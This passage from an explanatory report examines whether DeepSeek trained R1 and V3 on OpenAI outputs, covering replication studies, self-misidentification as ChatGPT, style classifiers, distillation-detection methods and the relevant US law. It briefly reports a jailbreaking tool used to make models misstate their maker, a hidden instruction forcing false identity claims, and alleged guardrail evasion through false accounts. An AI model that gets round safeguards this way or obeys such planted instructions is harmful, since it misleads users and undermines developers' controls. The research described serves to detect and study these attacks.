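Still, DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 was easy to confuse with what OpenAI alleged. DeepSeek announced the six distilled models along with R1 and put "Distill" in their names, just before newspapers reported OpenAI's complaint. Some stories presented DeepSeek's praise of distillation alongside the complaint, as if DeepSeek had been defending what OpenAI accused it of. Many people who thought they were running R1 on a laptop were running one of the small Qwen models, because R1 is far too large for a laptop.

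DeepSeek's published results support the allegations in one respect. They show that a developer with a strong reasoning model's full chains of thought can pass much of its ability to another model through fine-tuning alone, and that DeepSeek knew how to do this. They do not show that DeepSeek had such text from OpenAI. DeepSeek fine-tuned its student models on hundreds of thousands of complete chains of thought, but OpenAI was hiding o1's.

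### How much OpenAI's outputs could have mattered

On 28 January 2025, the day Sacks spoke of substantial evidence, Mark Chen, who helped lead OpenAI's research, congratulated DeepSeek on X and wrote that its paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on the way to o1. Chen was well placed to judge because he knew how OpenAI had built o1, which hardly anyone outside the company did, and he had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. However, he was speaking of ideas, and a company can discover a method independently and still use somebody else's data to save work. He also thought the reaction to R1 was overblown, particularly about costs. In March, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also credited DeepSeek with "genuine technological breakthroughs of its own" and warned policymakers against attributing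 everything to theft and propaganda. Huot-Marchand (2025) quotes the passage in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*.

Other laboratories soon got the R1-Zero method to work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, list several such projects and add their own. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 27 hours on eight chips and reached 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied a modified version, DAPO, to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and reached 50 per cent, slightly above DeepSeek's 47.

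These results support the method more than they support DeepSeek's account of its data. The models were far smaller than V3 and scored well below R1-Zero. Most of them also started from Qwen2.5, and Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had trained those base models on text that joined questions to their answers. Qwen2.5's mathematical models readily answered questions without any prompting format, almost as if they had already been fine-tuned. Some of the ability that the models seemed to learn by trial and error may therefore have been there from the start. When the same team tried a small Llama model, reinforcement learning barely helped until they gave the model extra training on mathematical text.

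The researchers put 500 mathematics questions to the base model, V3-Base, before any reinforcement learning, and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". DeepSeek had presented such reflection as something that emerged during R1-Zero's training, but reinforcement learning only made it more frequent. The researchers also traced some of the growth in answer length to the scoring formula, which penalises a long wrong answer less per word than a short one.

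V3-Base must have picked up the habit of writing phrases like "wait, that's wrong" from its training text. People often write such phrases on forums, and ChatGPT's answers were on the web as well, so the habit alone does not identify its source. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the Nature paper, explained to Science News why the base model's earlier training matters. If all of a model's guesses at a problem are wrong, it gets no reward and learns nothing, so DeepSeek needed a base model that could already guess fairly well. The article, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, adds that OpenAI text in the web data may have helped V3-Base do so.

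Nobody has measured how large that help was, but there are reasons to think it was modest. Of all the base models that Liu and colleagues tested, V3-Base was the least inclined to answer a question when given no prompting format, and they describe it as nearly a pure base model. One would expect a model trained on large quantities of ChatGPT's question-and-answer text to answer more readily. V3-Base also could not have learned o1's chain of thought from the web, because OpenAI kept it hidden.

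For the Nature supplement, DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning could improve a model's reasoning without any exposure to o1's output. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model released in August 2024, a month before the o1 preview. After training, the model did much better on AIME than GPT-4o or Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The result shows that o1 output wasn't necessary, at least for a small model, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from GPT-4, whose answers had been spreading across the web since March 2023.

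Deliberate distillation could have helped most with skills R1-Zero lacked, such as conversation and clear formatting, which are also closer to those on the US agencies' list. A few thousand examples from OpenAI's models could also have replaced the cold-start set and saved DeepSeek from having to clean up R1-Zero's prose. Such examples are a much less likely source of R1's mathematical ability, because R1-Zero had come within two points of R1 on AIME with no worked examples. DeepSeek has released V3-Base publicly, so a laboratory with enough chips could repeat R1-Zero's training and check the result.

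## The points in dispute: traces in the models' text, and the law

DeepSeek has not published its training data and OpenAI has not published its logs, but anyone can study what the models write. Since V3 came out, researchers have found several signs of OpenAI's models in DeepSeek's text. The origin of these signs is much harder to determine, because OpenAI's answers can leave the same traces whether they were bought through an API or collected from a forum by a crawler.

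### A model that called itself ChatGPT

Users noticed almost immediately that V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Neowin quotes one reply in which it did so, "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture". The article also quotes a post of 27 December 2024 by the AI researcher Lucas Beyer. In his eight attempts, V3 identified itself as ChatGPT five times and as DeepSeek-V3 three times.

A model can learn to call itself ChatGPT without its developer using OpenAI's API. Suppose a web crawl contains 1,000 pages where someone has asked an AI system what it is and posted the reply. ChatGPT has the most users, so 700 of the replies begin "I'm ChatGPT", and the other 300 name Claude, Gemini and other systems. None names DeepSeek-V3, which does not exist yet. Training minimizes the sum of −log *p* over all the text, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. For these pages, the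 sum is smallest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of the replies, so the base model gives "ChatGPT" a probability of 0.7 after "I'm". DeepSeek can correct this during fine-tuning with examples that contain the right name. If it uses too few, some of the habit remains, and a user who asks eight times may well get "ChatGPT" five times.

Fine-tuning on answers bought from OpenAI could also lead a model to call itself ChatGPT, if some of those answers mentioned the name. But a developer who wanted to hide where the answers came from could search for the name and delete those sentences. V3's mistake suggests careless filtering, but it doesn't show whether the text came from the web or from an API.

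In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such confusion. They rewrote 50 prompts with a jailbreaking tool, software that looks for ways past a model's safety training, until models misidentified their maker. V3 claimed another model's identity in about 25 per cent of attempts and R1 in 29 per cent. When the researchers excluded prompts that contained identity-related words, the figures fell to 7 per cent for V3 and 5 per cent for R1.

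Lee and colleagues took high scores as a sign of distillation, but their other results make that doubtful. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 29 per cent, the same as R1, while Meta's fine-tuned version scored 8 per cent. Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model scored 21 per cent as a base model and zero after fine-tuning. The score evidently depends heavily on how thoroughly a developer has taught a model its own name. Microsoft's Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as explicitly designed for GPT distillation, did not get the highest score, because it mostly said that Microsoft had made it, alone or with OpenAI. The researchers thought that base models probably pick up other models' outputs from the web, and acknowledged that some of their prompts could have induced false answers.

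The mistake was also common before V3. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found it in 7 of 27 models and cited an earlier case in which Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin. They attributed the mistake to hallucination because the confused models' outputs differed from one another overall. That difference is good evidence against a company having simply relabelled another's model, but weaker evidence against it having trained on some of that model's answers. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, with five naming OpenAI and four naming DeepSeek.

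Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a much later model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, still called itself ChatGPT in 64 per cent of fresh conversations. Tian also found that a hidden instruction could make every model tested claim a false identity, and concluded that models' statements about their own identity were "useless in either direction" for identifying them.

### Resemblances in style

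Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported in March 2025 that 74.2 per cent of R1's texts matched the style of OpenAI's models. It used three classifiers, programs that sort texts by their likely source, and trained them on writing by Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. It attributed a text to one of these sources only if all three classifiers agreed. According to Digital Journal, the company reports 99.88 per cent precision and a false-positive rate of 0.04 per cent for the method.

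Copyleaks had not trained the classifiers on any text by DeepSeek. A program trained to recognise only Spanish, German, Finnish and Korean would probably label a Portuguese text as Spanish, and the classifiers may have attributed R1's texts to OpenAI for a similar reason. But the classifiers could also disagree and leave a text unassigned, so the high figure for R1 does suggest a real resemblance. However, *Did DeepSeek-R1 Train on OpenAI's Model?* (Aimuengheuwa, 2025) reports that the same study rated Phi-4 as 99.3 per cent independent. If Lee and colleagues are right about how Microsoft made Phi-4, the method missed a case of distillation from OpenAI's models.

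Classifiers trained on DeepSeek's writing can recognise it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one on texts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and it identified the source of new texts with 97.1 per cent accuracy. A model's style can also change without any training. Tian found that when one model takes over a conversation from another, it starts to write like the earlier model. A classifier identified a DeepSeek model 97 per cent of the time in its own conversations, but only 72 per cent of the time when the model was continuing one of Claude's.

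The best stylistic evidence of deliberate training comes from *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024). Mansour and Heckel put questions from OpenHermes, a public collection of prompts for fine-tuning, to seven models and trained a small classifier to tell each pair of models apart. It did fairly well on every pair except V3 and GPT-4o, where it was wrong 48.7 per cent of the time, close to chance. A much stronger classifier was still wrong 30 per cent of the time on that pair.

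When Mansour and Heckel used prompts from two other public collections, Alpaca and UltraChat, both classifiers could separate V3 from GPT-4o much more easily. Web contamination should make V3 resemble GPT-4o on all sorts of questions. A resemblance concentrated on one collection suggests that DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on GPT-4o's answers to that collection, as Mansour and Heckel hypothesise. To check that such fine-tuning makes models harder to tell apart, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 OpenHermes prompts. The stronger classifier's accuracy at telling Qwen from GPT-4o fell from 97.4 to 79.8 per cent.

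Even so, DeepSeek may not have bought the answers. Anyone can download OpenHermes, which includes answers written mostly by GPT-4. Using it would have been a deliberate choice to train on OpenAI's output, but would not have required an OpenAI account. The result also concerns V3, and is relevant to R1 mainly because DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for R1's general answers. It has little bearing on R1's mathematics.

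### Testing R1 against an older DeepSeek model

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of R1 itself. Most of the researchers work at Berkeley, and one works at OpenAI, which was also among the donors that supported the research.

A model that has trained on a teacher's answers should assign them a higher probability than it did before. But some answers are easy for any model to predict, so the researchers compare the suspect with an earlier model from the same developer. For each candidate teacher they calculate ℓ<sub>R</sub> − ℓ<sub>S</sub>, where ℓ is the average of −log *p* per token of the teacher's answers, *p* is the probability the model assigns to the token, R is the earlier model and S is the suspect. If ℓ falls from 1.2 for R to 0.8 for S on o1's answers, and from 1.1 to 0.9 on Claude's, then o1 scores 0.4,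 Claude scores 0.2, and o1 is the better match.

The method worked very well on models whose teacher the researchers already knew. It identified the right teacher for all 19 of the small models they had distilled themselves, and for all seven of the published models they tested that DeepSeek or other developers had distilled from R1. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

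When applied to R1, the method ranked o1 near the top, along with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in November 2024. Alibaba let users see QwQ's full reasoning and published the model under a permissive licence, so training on its output would not have broken OpenAI's rules.

The researchers' second test was specific to o1 and its successor o3, which use unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation marks. They replaced each non-ASCII character in o1's answers with a code (a bullet point becomes "\u2022") and measured how much less predictable this made the answers, again relative to an earlier model. A large positive gap suggests training on o1's output.

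| Model tested | Trained on o1's output? | Earlier model used for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small models | Yes, by the researchers | Each model before that training | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Nine Llama and Gemma models | Presumably not | Earlier Llama and Gemma models | −0.073 to 0.037 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Disputed | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.937 |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B | Unknown | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.321 |
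| OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B | Unknown | GPT-2 XL | 0.831 |

R1's gap is about 13 times the largest among the models known to have trained on o1. So large a figure seems unlikely to measure only o1's influence. The choice of comparison model is a more likely cause, since GPT-OSS-120B's gap more than doubled when the researchers replaced a close relative with the very old GPT-2 XL. For R1 they used DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a far smaller model that DeepSeek released in January 2024. Everything DeepSeek changed over the following year contributes to the gap, including the addition of new web pages, many containing ChatGPT's answers. V3-Base would have been a better comparison for measuring o1's influence, because R1 shares its web text.

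The method also depends on seeing the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's chains of thought and kept only its final answers, they never correctly identified it as the teacher of its own distilled models. They argue that o1's hidden reasoning makes their method underestimate o1 as a possible teacher. If so, o1's high ranking is more suspicious than it looks, but the hidden reasoning also makes any ranking of o1 less reliable. They call their findings on R1 preliminary and insufficient for a definite conclusion.

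Newer detection methods would be hard to apply to this case. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) detected every distilled model in a small trial at a significance level of 2 per cent, but it too relied on the teacher's reasoning. The technique in *Watermark Basins* (2026) works only if the teacher's owner hid a statistical pattern in the teacher's text beforehand.

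### What o1's hidden reasoning implies

A developer cannot fine-tune a model on reasoning that the developer has never seen. Rawat and colleagues found that, on one set of problems, o1's visible output, including the summary of its reasoning, averaged 840 words, while R1's averaged 5,086. A fine-tuned model picks up the length of its examples, so training on o1's visible output would have produced a much terser model than R1, without R1's long passages of doubt and rechecking.

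To fully copy o1's reasoning, DeepSeek would have needed access to the hidden text. The "reasoning outputs" that OpenAI described to the House committee may have been this text, but OpenAI has not published an example. Using o1 only as a grader might still have broken OpenAI's terms, but it would not make R1 a copy of o1.

In Lee and colleagues' study, R1's mathematical answers were rated as very similar to those of o1-preview, but this is poor evidence of distillation. A model rated the similarity on a scale from 1 to 5, and R1 scored 4.68, the same as OpenAI's own o1-mini. Yet the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had openly distilled from R1 scored only 3.77 when compared with R1. Two strong models that solve the same problem correctly will also often write similar solutions.

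### Contract and copyright

The House committee called the alleged distillation "unlawful", but several areas of law could apply, and each would require OpenAI to prove something different.

Breach of contract is the most obvious claim. OpenAI would have to show that DeepSeek, or somebody acting for it, accepted OpenAI's terms and then used the output to develop a competing model. Proof that DeepSeek employees held the accounts would matter a great deal. How DeepSeek obtained the text would matter too, since a company that downloads GPT-4's answers from a public collection has not necessarily agreed to those terms.

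A court might decline to enforce the terms even then. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, conclude that the terms' enforceability is questionable, and that bans on competition would probably be harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses. One obstacle is preemption, the principle that federal copyright law overrides state law that does the same job. If copyright leaves a text free for anyone to copy, a company may not be able to forbid copying by contract. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim of this kind against Google by Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics. Genius's terms forbade commercial copying, but it did not own the lyrics. Courts elsewhere in the United States have been more willing to enforce such contracts.

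When Henderson and Lemley wrote, AI developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sued for damages or an injunction. They thought this was probably because the developers' legal position was weak.

A copyright claim looks even weaker. OpenAI would need to own a copyright in the answers, and US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in March 2025. Henderson and Lemley consider model outputs largely uncopyrightable for this reason, and OpenAI's terms assign any rights it has in an answer to the user who requested it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, is unlikely to help much against DeepSeek's alleged evasion of guardrails if copyright does not protect the answers.

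### Trade secrets and computer access

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner must also show that someone obtained, used or disclosed the secret wrongfully. Ordinary ChatGPT answers fit the definition poorly because OpenAI sells them to the public. The hidden reasoning of o1 fits it much better, because OpenAI withheld that reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for doing so.

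The act treats misrepresentation as an improper way of obtaining a secret, so the use of accounts under false names would help OpenAI's case. It also treats reverse engineering and independent discovery as proper, so DeepSeek could argue that it had only studied a product on sale or, as it maintains in its paper, that it had found the method itself. OpenAI might reply that the amount of output collected mattered. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that collecting a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone was free to request a single quote.

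The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. That ruling would seem to apply to a customer who pays for GPT-4's answers and then trains a rival model on them.

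A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is more plausible if DeepSeek's staff had no right to access OpenAI's systems at all. OpenAI does not offer its API in China, and a source told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Microsoft had blocked accounts they believed were DeepSeek's. In 2016 a federal appeals court found a company liable for continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. OpenAI would need to show something comparable, such as DeepSeek employees returning under new names after a block. For the claim to concern R1, OpenAI would also need to show that this happened before R1's release. Henderson and Lemley expect the act to offer AI developers only limited help.

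On 3 February 2025, reporters in Tokyo asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about litigation. "No, we have no plans to sue DeepSeek right now," he said, according to an Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post. His answer is weak evidence of how strong OpenAI's case was, because the company could have had other reasons not to sue. A lawsuit would have let DeepSeek's lawyers demand OpenAI's logs and perhaps ask about OpenAI's own training data, and a US judgment might have been hard to enforce in China.

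### The charge of double standards

Some people derided OpenAI's complaint because OpenAI had trained its own models on books, articles and web pages without asking most of the people who wrote them. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions"* (2025) quotes a passage in which Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in developers who call their own training on public data fair use and then try to stop others from doing the same.

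OpenAI's defenders can reply that the two cases differ. OpenAI maintains that copyright law permits training on publicly available text. DeepSeek's staff, if the allegations are true, agreed to a contract and broke it, used false names to avoid detection, and did so to build a direct substitute for the product they were querying. The false names are the strongest part of this reply. The contract argument is weaker, because many websites' terms also forbid scraping, and Henderson and Lemley cite press allegations that OpenAI trained on material from YouTube, which Google owns. This weakens OpenAI's moral case, though it would not excuse DeepSeek in court if it had broken an enforceable contract. It may also affect how willing legislators are to give AI outputs a protection that the people who wrote the training data did not get. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which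 uses of AI to forbid than leave it to companies' terms.

Despite their rhetoric, both governments accept that distillation can be legitimate. The White House memo of April 2026 distinguishes legitimate distillation from covert distillation and objects only to the covert kind. In September 2026, the month of the US agencies' advisory, China's position was that distillation is a neutral technique and common practice in the industry. China is right about that, but its point does not answer the American accusation, which is about false accounts and evaded restrictions.
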